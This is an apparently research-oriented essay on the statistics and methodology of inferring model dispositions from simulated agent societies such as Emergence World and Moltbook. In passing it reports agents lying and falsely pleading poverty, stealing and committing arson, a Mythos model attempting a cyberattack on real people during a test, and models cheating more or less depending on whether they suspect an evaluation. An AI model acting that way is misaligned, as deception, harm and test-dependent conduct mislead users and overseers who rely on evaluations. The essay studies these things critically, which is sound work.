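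Later work narrowed the result. Niu, Cai and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Price Fluctuation in Continuous Double Auctions*, report that two critics, Cliff and Bruten, tried other patterns of supply and demand and found that the random traders did poorly, especially at reaching the predicted price. The result also depends on the programs drawing new prices after each trade, which in the original market cancelled all outstanding bids and offers. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this redrawing and finds that avoiding losses is then no longer enough for an efficient market.

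These objections weaken the claim that markets in general can work without intelligent traders. But they strengthen the warning for anyone judging an agent society, because a minor rule can determine whether the members' abilities affect the outcome at all.

### Correlations between groups

A comparison across many groups can even get the direction of a relationship between individual traits wrong. Robinson showed this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using American data on birthplace and literacy. People born abroad were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.118), but states with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy rates (a correlation of −0.526). This happened because immigrants tended to settle in states where the rest of the population was more literate.

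Inferring an individual-level relationship from a group-level one is called the ecological fallacy. Selvin introduced the name in 1958, according to a passage by Hubert and Wainer quoted in Gelman's *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011). In mixed agent societies, if towns with more Grok agents had more theft, it would be a mistake to conclude that Grok agents steal more, because the other agents might be stealing from them. When the logs record who did what, researchers can easily avoid this error by counting each agent's thefts.

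### How strongly an outcome favours one disposition

All of these results concern what an outcome fails to rule out. To measure what it does support, a researcher can compare how probable it would be under two rival dispositions:

P(outcome | disposition A, setup) / P(outcome | disposition B, setup)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the group outcome if hypothesis A about the members is true, divided by its probability if hypothesis B is true. Multiplying the odds of A against B before the run by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic the outcome, and a ratio of 20 turns even odds into 20 to 1.

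Niu and colleagues simulated a market of ten buyers and ten sellers 400 times with traders who bid at random within their budgets, and 400 times with traders who used a strategy designed by Gjerstad and Dickhaut. Price fluctuation here is the typical distance of prices from the theoretical price, as a percentage of that price.

| Traders | Efficiency: mean (standard deviation) | Price fluctuation: mean (standard deviation) |
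|---|---|---|
| Random within budget | 95.7% (1.5) | 15.6 (1.4) |
| Strategic | 99.2% (0.5) | 4.2 (1.1) |

Suppose an observer doesn't know which kind of trader is in a market and learns only that its efficiency was above 90%. Average efficiency is several standard deviations above 90% for both kinds of trader, so both kinds of market nearly always exceed that threshold. The likelihood ratio in favour of strategic traders is at most about 1.08, whatever the shape of the two distributions. An observer who started with even odds should therefore stay close to them.

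If the observer instead learns that price fluctuation was below 10, the ratio is at least 17, again without assuming anything about the distributions. If the distributions were bell curves, it would be about 60,000. A single run of the same market can therefore provide almost no evidence about its traders or a great deal, depending on which outcome the observer looks at.

An outcome also provides more evidence about the group's members when it is reported precisely. An exact efficiency reading of 99% would favour strategic traders by roughly 25 to 1 if the distributions were bell curves, whereas "above 90%" hardly favours them at all. Labels such as "survived" or "collapsed" discard evidence in the same way.

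One outcome can also be much stronger evidence than its opposite. In Granovetter's city, thresholds are evenly spread. In a second city, 1% of people riot unprompted and nobody else ever joins in. A random crowd of 100 produces at most one rioter about 51% of the time in the first city and 74% of the time in the second. A quiet crowd therefore favours the second city by a ratio of only about 1.5, although nearly everyone in the first would riot if enough others did. If all 100 people riot, the crowd almost certainly came from the first city. That happens in just under 3% of random crowds there, but in the second city all 100 people would have to be instigators, which has a probability of 1 in 10<sup>200</sup>.

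Agents in a town without crime may be unwilling to steal, or they may be willing to steal only after another agent does, and none did. A violent town can be more informative, because its agents have at least shown that they will commit crimes in some of the situations they met.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance for a new agent society. Researchers can estimate them by running agents with known dispositions, including agents that act at random, through the same setup. Without such runs, the ratio is a guess, but it's still worth writing down the rival disposition and asking whether it would have produced a different result.

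### When groups reveal more than single tests

The feedback that makes groups hard to interpret can also make small differences easier to see. Suppose that an agent robbed by another steals back with probability r, that its victim then does the same, and so on until someone lets the matter rest. The expected number of thefts in the feud, including the first, is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The average feud has five thefts if r is 0.8 and ten if r is 0.9, so a modest difference in readiness to retaliate doubles the amount of theft.

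With single prompts, a researcher would need about 200 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level. Comparing the lengths of feuds would take about 35 feuds per model. Those 70 feuds would contain more than 500 decisions about whether to retaliate, compared with about 400 single-prompt trials, but the agents would generate the decisions without anyone having to write a prompt for each one.

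Anything else that changes r has the same effect. If a new rule made thefts harder to notice and lowered retaliation from 0.9 to 0.8, it would halve the average feud without any change in the model. Amplification therefore helps reveal a difference between models only when the rest of the setup is the same.

Agent societies also reach situations that no tester wrote, which is how researchers found the Claude agents falsely pleading poverty. Even one world is valuable for this kind of discovery because a single clear instance shows that a behaviour is possible, though estimating how often it happens takes many more.

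### "Only the model differed, so the model caused it"

This argument has more force in a simulation than in most of social science. People choose where to live and whom to join, so towns of different people usually differ in many other ways. In a simulation, the researcher assigns the model, and two towns can start from exactly the same state. If their average outcomes still differ over enough repeat runs, the choice of model caused the difference. In symbols, the causal effect of using model A instead of model B is

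E[Y | model A, setup] − E[Y | model B, setup]

where E means the average over many runs.

One run with each model isn't enough to show that the models tend to produce different outcomes. If a researcher draws two crowds from Granovetter's city, there is about a 50% chance that one will have at most one rioter while the other has two or more. Someone who believed that the crowds came from different cities would take this contrast as confirmation. A researcher could make the same mistake with two towns that run on different models but would have the same average outcome over many runs.

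An experiment establishes a causal effect only for the setup it tested, and the effect can reverse in another. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that replacing random traders with learning traders sharply increases market efficiency when prices remain in place after a trade, but slightly reduces it when everyone draws new prices.

Nor does the effect reveal which property of the model was responsible. Replacing a model changes its willingness to break rules, but also its skill with tools, its memory for earlier events, the length of its messages and how much it does in a turn. Any of these could change the crime count. The number of crimes a researcher should expect in a world is

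Σ n(s) × P(crime | s)

where the sum runs over all situations s, and n(s) is how often agents are in that situation. Only the second factor is the disposition to commit crimes. The model can affect the first as well, through everything its agents did earlier.

Suppose two models have the same disposition to steal. Their agents steal in 1% of turns when they have enough credits and in 20% when they are nearly broke. Model A's agents manage money well and are nearly broke in 5% of their turns, while model B's agents manage it badly and are nearly broke in 50%. Over 1,000 turns, we would expect about 20 thefts in the town running on model A and about 105 in the town running on model B.

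Choosing model B caused the extra thefts, so a company deciding which model to deploy in such a town would have good reason to prefer A. But it would be a mistake to conclude that B is more inclined to steal. Teaching B to budget might reduce theft more than training it to respect property.

Managing money badly is also a tendency of the model, but it is different from a tendency to steal, and it would lead to different predictions in a town where credits were plentiful. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare the models' theft rates among agents that were equally short of money, which requires logs of each agent's circumstances as well as its crimes.

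## Checking the roles, instructions, incentives and tools

The people who built the town partly determine how often an agent runs short of money and what it reads when that happens. Their rules, rewards and role descriptions can push agents towards the behaviour that the study counts. A researcher can look for these pushes by reading the prompts before the run, which takes little effort compared with running ten agents for two weeks.

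### An audit procedure

1. Write down which tool calls or statements will count as the behaviour under study.
2. Save everything that one agent in each role receives during a turn: the system prompt, tool descriptions, memories, messages and results of its own calls.
3. List every reward an agent can earn and every cost it can suffer, with the cheapest way to obtain or avoid each one.
4. Mark every passage or reward that invites the behaviour, forbids it or merely names it.
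5. For each marked passage, ask whether the simulation would still run without it.
6. List every setting that changes between worlds along with the model.
7. Find out who else can put text in front of the agents, including outsiders, news feeds and other language models.

Even naming a behaviour matters, because an agent that reads about arson every turn doesn't have to come up with the idea. The question about removing passages adapts a test from *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a large audit of agent simulations. Under that test, an instruction steers the result if the simulation would run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. An order to act sceptically in a study of rumours steers the result, but a required reply format doesn't, because the software needs it. Studies designed to find out how a certain kind of agent behaves are an exception. For example, researchers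 who want to know how selfish agents share money may tell their agents to be selfish.

### Emergence World's prompts

Akkil and colleagues published enough of their prompts for a reader to work through most of these steps. The table marks passages that are relevant to crime or deception.

| Text the agent reads | What it invites | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| "Influence" need | Asserting "social dominance", with punching and intimidation among the examples | Physical violence, as "criminal" |
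| Explanation of credits | Theft, by naming the tool and showing how to call it | Theft, as illegal and "not recommended" |
| Arson tool | Arson by a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos" | Arson by anyone else |
| Conflict mediator's role | "Physical confrontations" and pressure through credits | Nothing |
| Intelligence specialist's role | "Take what you can"; trade, expose or weaponise information | Nothing |
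| Behaviour analyst's role | Testing others' trust and spreading "strategic information" | Nothing |

Influence is one of an agent's four needs, along with energy, knowledge and self-care. An agent can restore it by getting a proposal accepted, writing a good blog post, posting on the billboard or acting physically on someone. Some of these are harder than others. A proposal needs other agents' votes, and a reviewing model rejects blog posts that are too short or have no picture. A punch needs only a victim close by, and although it is illegal, no authority punishes it. But a hug is just as easy and is legal, and elsewhere in the prompt the designers urge agents to hug, kiss and flirt. So if a model's agents punch when they could hug, the model has shown some preference, unless punching restores more Influence, and the paper doesn't give the amounts.

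The incentive to steal is stronger because agents need credits to survive and one theft can bring in more than three times what they started with. Agents also read in the prompt that stealing can damage relationships "if you get caught", but they read in the tool's description that the victim and anyone nearby will know who did it.

Akkil and colleagues write that the three criminal tools exist to create "genuine moral dilemmas". The arson tool's description partly settles the dilemma, because it specifies who should use the tool. An agent can therefore decide by asking whether its character is the type to burn a building, and a model willing to play a villain can answer yes.

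An auditor has to read the full text of each role, not just its label. The designers told the "conflict mediator" to "manufacture productive conflict" and described complacency as the enemy, although the label sounds like a peacemaker's. In the Grok world's first recorded fight, the intelligence specialist punched the mediator. The mediator punched back, saying "punch the complacency out!" This echo of its instructions strongly suggests that the role text shaped at least how the agent presented the act.

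Role text doesn't explain everything, though. In the mixed world, the conflict mediator and the resource strategist both ran on Gemini. The mediator broke the rules in 0.6% of its actions, while the strategist, whose role doesn't mention physical force, broke them in 7.8%. If role wording alone drove the violence, the mediator should have been more violent.

Good behaviour needs to be checked in the same way. On the first day in the Claude world, the resource strategist proposed a tax on inaction, but its role text already included the idea that the economy should "punish inaction". In the mixed world, two Claude agents published research that built on each other's papers, and one of them built a brick monument to dead agents. Akkil and colleagues present this as the kind of constructive behaviour that short tests miss. But every agent's prompt described scientific exploration as the richest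 calling in the town, and the agent that built the monument had the job of preserving shared history.

Behaviour that goes against an agent's instructions is better evidence about the model than behaviour that follows them. The designers told every agent not to "simply vote 'for' everything", but the Claude agents still cast almost all their votes in favour.

### Which acts did the rules forbid?

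Akkil and colleagues write that every agent saw explicit prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and resource hoarding in the constitution, the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Their appendix reproduces the constitution, the prompt template and the descriptions of the three criminal tools, but the prohibitions there cover only violence, theft and arson. The constitution's five articles deal with amendments, civic participation, contribution, identity and credits, and forbid none of the five acts.

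The paper defines "soft violations", which include deception, as acts that break no explicit rule. This conflicts with the list of prohibitions. The Claude agents' lies are evidence about their honesty whichever is correct, but they are evidence of disobedience only if the agents had read a rule against lying.

Intimidation has a similar problem. The prompt lists it as a way to restore Influence but forbids "physical violence", which may or may not include threats. A crime total that includes intimidation therefore counts an act the prompt recommends and doesn't clearly prohibit.

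An excerpt from a prompt can also omit wording that invites a behavior. In the appendix's passage on prohibitions, the sentence about Influence appears as a verbatim quotation, but without the parenthesis that names punching and intimidation. That parenthesis appears only in the full prompt template, several pages earlier. The template also has slots for each agent's personality traits, but the paper doesn't publish the traits used.

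### Settings that change with the model

Each agent's prompt contained the line "Your brain is powered by", followed by the name of its model, so the text was not the same in every world. Models are trained on a lot of text about AI products, including descriptions of their characters, so an agent told it runs on Grok may act the way that text describes Grok. Nobody has shown that this happened in Emergence World. Deleting the line, or giving every agent the same model name, would be an easy way to remove the doubt.

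Other differences are outside the prompt. The Grok world ran on a non-reasoning version, and the paper doesn't specify how much the other models reasoned. The paper's table lists the mixed world's Grok model as "grok-4-1-fast", without the "non-reasoning" suffix. This is probably an abbreviation, since the table shortens other names too. But if the mixed world used a reasoning version, its Grok agents' much lower crime rate could be due to reasoning rather than their neighbours.

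The vendor-default temperatures could also have a large effect. If the odds between two possible next words are *o* at a temperature of 1, they are *o*<sup>1/*T*</sup> at temperature *T*. Suppose a model chooses between a crime and a lawful act in a single word, and the odds of the crime are 1 to 99 at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, they fall to about 1 to 700, so the model would commit about a seventh as many crimes. Real tool calls are many words long, so the effect on an actual town could be larger or smaller.

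Whether these settings are confounds depends on the claim. A company choosing between products will probably use the vendors' default settings, so it can treat them as part of the product. A researcher comparing the models' dispositions should match the settings where possible and report any that still differ.

### Can shared text favour one model?

An obvious objection to this audit is that nearly all of the text was the same in every world. If every town had an arson tool and a belligerent mediator, the tool and the mediator can't explain why only some towns burned.

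The reply would succeed if every model responded to the text in the same way. But models may differ in how literally they play a role. Let *b* be a model's crime rate without any invitation, *t* the strength of the invitation in the text, and *k* how far the model acts on such invitations. A simple model of the crime rate is

crime rate = *b* + *kt*

and the difference between two models is

(*b*₁ − *b*₂) + (*k*₁ − *k*₂)*t*

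The shared text cancels out only if the two values of *k* are equal. Suppose both models have a *b* of 0.5% and *t* is 5%. If one model ignores invitations (*k* = 0) and the other mostly follows them (*k* = 0.8), their crime rates are 0.5% and 4.5%. The two models would have the same crime rate in a town with neutral text.

In an informal experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a large difference of this kind between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. On a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When peralice added one line to both prompts, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates fell to 53% and 7%, which doubled the gap between the models from 23 to 46 percentage points. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice describes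 it as very tentative.

Akkil and colleagues argue that crime in their towns depends on the model, not the role. The risk researcher character, for example, broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions in the Grok world and in none of its 1,826 actions in the Claude world, with the same role text in both. This shows that the role didn't determine the behaviour, but the comparison can't separate *b* from *k*, because both agents read the invitation.

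A high *k* is also a disposition, and it matters to anyone who plans to give agents aggressive instructions. But it differs from a disposition to be violent, and it predicts a peaceful town once the invitations are removed. Researchers have to vary the text to estimate the two separately.

### The PIMMUR audit

Many simulations have similar problems. The revised version of *The PIMMUR Principles*, published in September 2026, checks 576 studies in 350 papers against six principles whose initials spell PIMMUR.

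| Principle | What it requires | Studies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to statistics that the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information over time | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts don't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
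| Unawareness | Models can't work out what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims about human behaviour rest on human data | 36.1% |

Of the 576 studies, 91.1% fail at least one principle and only 14 clearly satisfy all six. The pass rates leave out studies that reported too little to judge, so the true rates are probably lower.

To test for minimal control, the team showed six language models each study's prompts and goal, and asked whether anything in the prompts could steer agents towards that goal. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of the prompts. The paper's abstract describes these as constraints that "pre-determined the outcome", which is a stronger claim than the models were asked to judge. The models also disagreed widely with each other. GPT-5.6 flagged 72% of prompts, while Gemini 3.7 flagged only 27%. On a sample of 33 simulations, their average agreement with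 human reviewers was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They tended to flag ordinary personality descriptions that the humans accepted. These disagreements are a reason to check a model's audit by hand.

In the unawareness check, the same six models read the instructions and tried to name the experiment and its expected result. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in an earlier pilot with older models. The pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the rise may come from the larger sample.

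Studies of open-ended agent societies, the category closest to Emergence World, usually pass on unawareness (87.5%) but often fail on minimal control (37.5% pass). There are only ten such studies, but the pattern makes sense because a free-form town has no famous textbook result for a model to recognise, and its designers have to write a lot of text to make it interesting.

The team also reproduced five published simulations, first as designed and then with the faults repaired. One simulated the spread of fake news among 30 agents, and its prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who ended up believing the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, a telephone game, agents passed a message along a chain of 15. The message's meaning drifted faster after the team removed an instruction to relay it "as accurately as possible".

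Another simulation gave three agents a list of who liked whom. They often settled into patterns that a psychological theory predicts, such as two friends with a common enemy. These patterns made up 61% of outcomes, but 34% when the agents had to infer the relationships from conversation. In a study of herd behaviour, agents switched to their peers' answer less often when they had to learn their peers' views by talking to them than when they were told how many had chosen each answer.

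The fifth result held when the team changed how newcomers learned about members. In the original simulation, newcomers to a network saw how many friends each member had, and a few members became far more popular than the rest. When newcomers instead chatted with every member, a similarly unequal network formed.

Four of the five effects weakened and one persisted, a milder result than the abstract's claim that such phenomena "often vanish or reverse". The team also chose simulations that already violated minimal control or unawareness, so the five aren't a random sample. In the friendship study, the repaired version used software to classify the agents' free-text opinions as positive or negative, and errors in that step could account for some of the drop. Still, the fake news result came from deleting a single instruction, which shows how much one sentence can contribute to a collective outcome.

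*The PIMMUR Principles* sets standards for simulations that make claims about human society and explicitly excludes research on how machine collectives behave. A study that uses a simulated town to learn about a model still needs minimal control and unawareness, because they help to show whether a behaviour comes from the agents or from the experimenter. It doesn't need human data or diverse personalities.

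### When a model suspects a test

A model may suspect that it is being tested even if it can't name the experiment. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

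A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during its own audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. But cheema objects that the company doesn't report how or how much the model's behaviour changed.

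In a simulated town, a model that suspects a safety test may commit fewer crimes than usual, while one that sees the town as a game may commit crimes it would avoid elsewhere. Emergence World's tool descriptions call the agents "characters", which gives them ample reason to think they are in a game. Researchers can search agents' diaries and logged thoughts for remarks about tests or games, and compare behaviour in turns with and without such remarks. This will miss suspicion that a model never puts into words.

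In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. They studied an incident in which an earlier Mythos model attempted a cyberattack on real people during a test at AISI. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

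Their argument applies only partly to a simulated town, because an agent that believes its victims there are fictional is correct. A crime in the town is weak evidence that the model would harm real people. It would be stronger evidence if the model also failed to tell simulations from real situations.

### Human steering on Moltbook

Sometimes the experimenter doesn't control what the agents read. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and became famous when its agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility towards humanity. But their owners could tell them what to post, and a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, which belonged to about 17,000 human accounts.

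Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human from autonomous activity by its timing. An agent left to itself wakes on a regular schedule, at least four hours apart, and decides whether to post. A human can prompt it at any moment. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts:

CoV = standard deviation of gaps / mean gap

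Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

The lower threshold probably misses many autonomous agents. If an agent wakes on a regular schedule but posts with probability *p* each time, the CoV of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its wakings. Interruptions can also make a regular account look human. An agent that posts every four hours but once goes 44 hours without posting has a CoV of about 1.4 over 21 gaps.

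Moltbook shut down for what Li describes as 44 hours, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li uses the restart as the main check on the method. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-operated accounts returned first. But elsewhere Li notes a high share of regular accounts in the days after the restart and explains it by saying that autonomous agents resumed before human operators did. These explanations conflict, which weakens the check.

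Li then traced six viral themes to the first account that posted each one. The religion, cryptocurrency promotion and talk of consciousness all began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the middle range, but Li attributes the theme to humans because it became about one-seventh as common after the restart. The evidence on the origin of the secret language claims was mixed. Posts about "my human" followed a suggestion in the site's instructions to agents, much as Emergence World's mediator followed its role.

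None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is weak evidence of human prompting. Timing could classify only four of the originators, and since 15.3% of accounts were autonomous, a random sample of four would include no autonomous accounts about half the time. The drop after the restart isn't a reliable sign of human prompting either, because posts about "my human" became 3.9 times rarer, a larger drop than for posts about the religion, consciousness or cryptocurrency.

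Other evidence of human involvement doesn't depend on this classification. Li found that four accounts wrote about a third of all the comments collected in the site's early period, and posted nearly all of those comments on one day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which points to coordinated scripts. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people triggered many of the posts.

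Even perfect timing data would show only what triggered a post. Each agent also had a personality file that its owner could write, so an agent that preached a new religion exactly every four hours might still have been following a human's instructions.

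## Repeating whole worlds

Even with fair prompts and matched settings, chance will almost always give two runs of the same town on the same model different histories. After a single run, a researcher can't tell which parts of that history would happen again.

### Where chance enters

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one. At a temperature of zero, the software should always take the most likely token, so the same text should always get the same reply.

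Hosted model services often break this rule. A service processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they go. With rounding to four digits, 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1000 when added from left to right, but 1001 when the two small numbers are added first. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference like this can decide which one ranks higher. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on randomness in agents, fixing the seed usually can't remove this variation in a hosted service.

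*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports a small, direct test of whether resending byte-identical requests with the same seed produces the same replies. With a hosted model, none of the four replies the team could compare matched the originals. On a server the team controlled, all 34 matched. The hosted service may have silently ignored the seed, but either way, researchers who use such a service can't rely on getting the same reply again.

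Setting the temperature to zero may do little to make repeated runs identical. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a six-player game that language models played in sets of ten games. At temperature zero, a set contained 5.5 different games on average, compared with 6.6 at 0.7. Two games counted as the same only if each of the six players made the same ten moves in both.

An agent society adds further sources of chance, such as the order of turns. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three agents speak in a random order each round. When agents act in real time, a slow reply can also change who acts first.

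Live data can also make repeated runs differ. All five published worlds in Emergence World received real weather and news on the same schedule, so different headlines are unlikely to explain their different endings. A repeat in another week would get different news, though Akkil and colleagues note that an experimenter can switch the feeds off.

Finally, a vendor can update a model without changing its name. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) avoided this by running a downloadable model on their own hardware and fixing its exact version before starting the first of their ten worlds.

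### How early differences grow

The Grok world had about 4,000 actions. If each had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming out differently in a rerun, the chance of repeating all of them would be 0.999<sup>4000</sup>, or about 2%. After the first difference, the agents read different text, which makes further differences likely.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this in coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They ran three models in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, ten times each, on 500 programming tasks. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions. Across ten runs of the same setup, the share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at a temperature of zero.

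The scores stayed within a few points of each other because each one averages 500 tasks. Results on single tasks were much less predictable. One agent solved 34% of the tasks on an average attempt, but over five attempts it solved 53% at least once and only 16% every time. A simulated town is more like one long task than an average of 500, so averaging does not reduce the effect of chance on its outcome.

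In a long task, an early mistake also has more time to affect the outcome. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the same personnel workflow three times and got three very different results. An agent that spends 50 steps on a bad approach may not have enough steps left to recover.

In a society, agents also copy and answer each other. In a simple example, a town's record starts with one gift and one theft, and each agent that acts copies an earlier act picked at random. In the long run, the share of thefts is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. About one town in ten will have fewer than 10% thefts and another one in ten will have more than 90%, even though every agent in every town follows the same rule. The share also settles early, usually moving by less than ten percentage points after the first 100 acts.

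Akkil and colleagues report that the Emergence World towns also separated early, with differences visible within the first week and the final labels "essentially fixed" by then. They hope to use this to predict how a deployment will end. But early separation isn't evidence that the models caused the differences, because chance alone produces it in the copying town.

Feedback can enlarge differences, but it doesn't always. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They described the same strategic character to the model in two formats and ran each version 30 times. The change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against programmed opponents, and by 75 points when two copies of GPT-5.2 played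 each other. Interaction also enlarged the effect for a Claude and a Gemini model, but slightly reduced it for a DeepSeek model. The starting difference here was deliberate, but one that arises by chance goes through the same feedback.

Some agents are also very consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 computer tasks. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), three models, each playing against itself, locked into cooperation in all ten repeats. But *WatchPoint* (2026) found that 113 of 980 web-development tasks passed in one run and failed in another, though both runs used a temperature of zero and should have matched.

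The amount of chance variation also depends on what the researcher measures. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 41 of 50 cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 22. For *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, 100 times for each of ten prompts. Repeat sampling accounted for 11% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 34% of the variance in their number. Researchers therefore have to rerun the whole world to measure the spread for their own setup and outcome.

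### What recurred in repeated societies

Kong and colleagues ran their three-agent conversations for 1,000 rounds, three times for each of five models. The agents kept using new words, but what they said stayed close in meaning to where it had started, and independent runs didn't drift far apart. Because this pattern held across models and repeats, it is unlikely to be an accident of one conversation. The team also ran six shorter conversations per model, which gave them more precise estimates of how much runs differed.

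Alisch and colleagues ran a larger society of fifty agents in ten worlds. The agents had different personas and no assigned goal, and they could post, message each other and join group chats. Every world started with the same personas and schedules and with empty memories. The team did not fix random seeds, so the worlds differed only through token sampling and its effect on the timing of turns.

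The broad pattern recurred every time. Agents first contacted many others, then settled into a few lasting pairs, which the team defined as pairs in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Of 37 measures of a whole world, 32 met the team's lenient standard for stability, a standard deviation less than 0.71 times the mean. But of the 31 measures the team plotted, 23 had a standard deviation below a quarter of the mean.

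Who paired with whom was mostly a matter of chance, though some pairs recurred more often than chance would explain. Out of 1,225 possible pairs, 544 became lasting pairs in at least one world, 370 of those in only one, and none in more than seven. Twenty-three pairs formed in four or more worlds, compared with about 12 expected if each agent had kept its number of lasting partners but the partners had been chosen at random.

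Someone who watched only the first world could have written a convincing account of why two particular agents became close, even though it was probably an accident. Even five worlds would usually have been too few to find the real effect. When the team took random sets of five from their ten worlds, the excess of recurring pairs was typically too small to distinguish from chance.

The study also includes a finding that disappeared when the team ran more worlds. In one world that ran on Llama 4 Scout, pairs whose first conversation was emotionally similar and unusually intense became lasting pairs at 1.39 times the usual rate. Over ten Llama worlds, the figure was 1.04, which isn't distinguishable from no effect.

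### The world is the unit of replication

All ten agents in the Claude world survived and all ten in the Grok world died, but there was only one world of each kind. If a single early event, such as a fire or a popular proposal, can decide the fate of a whole town, the twenty results may contain little more information than two. A standard test that treats them as independent would then overstate the evidence that the models differ. It gives a *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were the same) of about 0.00001.

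Agents in the same world influence each other, and earlier rounds or days influence later ones, so the sample size is the number of worlds. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* therefore counts independent games, not rounds, and Ye and colleagues likewise analyse whole runs.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost when they sample people in clusters, such as households or schools. For a world of *m* agents, the design effect is

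1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike two agents in the same world are than two agents from different worlds of the same setup. It is 0 if sharing a world makes no difference and 1 if all agents in a world always have the same result. Dividing the total number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would carry the same information about the average.

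With 5 worlds of 10 agents and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 50 agents carry about as much information as 9 independent ones. The table shows other ways to divide the same 50 agents.

| Worlds | Agents per world | Design effect | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.0 | 16.7 |
| 25 | 2 | 1.5 | 33.3 |

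Adding worlds always helps, but adding agents to a world soon stops helping. A world of any size carries no more information than 1/ρ independent agents, which is two in this example.

A researcher can't estimate ρ from one world, because it depends on how much worlds with the same setup differ. In the Grok town, the deaths may have been nearly independent, with each agent separately forgetting to recharge, or one shared failure may have caused them. Researchers would need repeat runs to find out which.

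### How many worlds are enough?

The answer depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher wants to say that a certain outcome, such as extinction, doesn't happen in a setup. If its true probability is *p*, the chance of seeing it in none of *k* worlds is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*k*</sup>

After three worlds without an extinction, the probability of extinction could still be as high as 63%. After ten, it could still be as high as 26%. Getting this upper bound below 5% takes 59 worlds without an extinction.

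An exact permutation test is a good way to test a claim that two models differ, because it makes no assumptions about the shape of the distributions. The researcher lists every way of dividing the worlds between the two models and counts how many give a difference at least as large as the real one. With three worlds per model, there are 20 divisions. Even if every world of one model had more crime than every world of the other, the real division and its mirror image would be equally extreme, so the two-sided *p*-value can't go below 2/20, or 0.10. With four worlds per model, there are 70 divisions, and the lowest possible *p*-value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

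| Worlds per model | Upper bound for an outcome that never occurred | Smallest possible two-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 53% | 0.029 |
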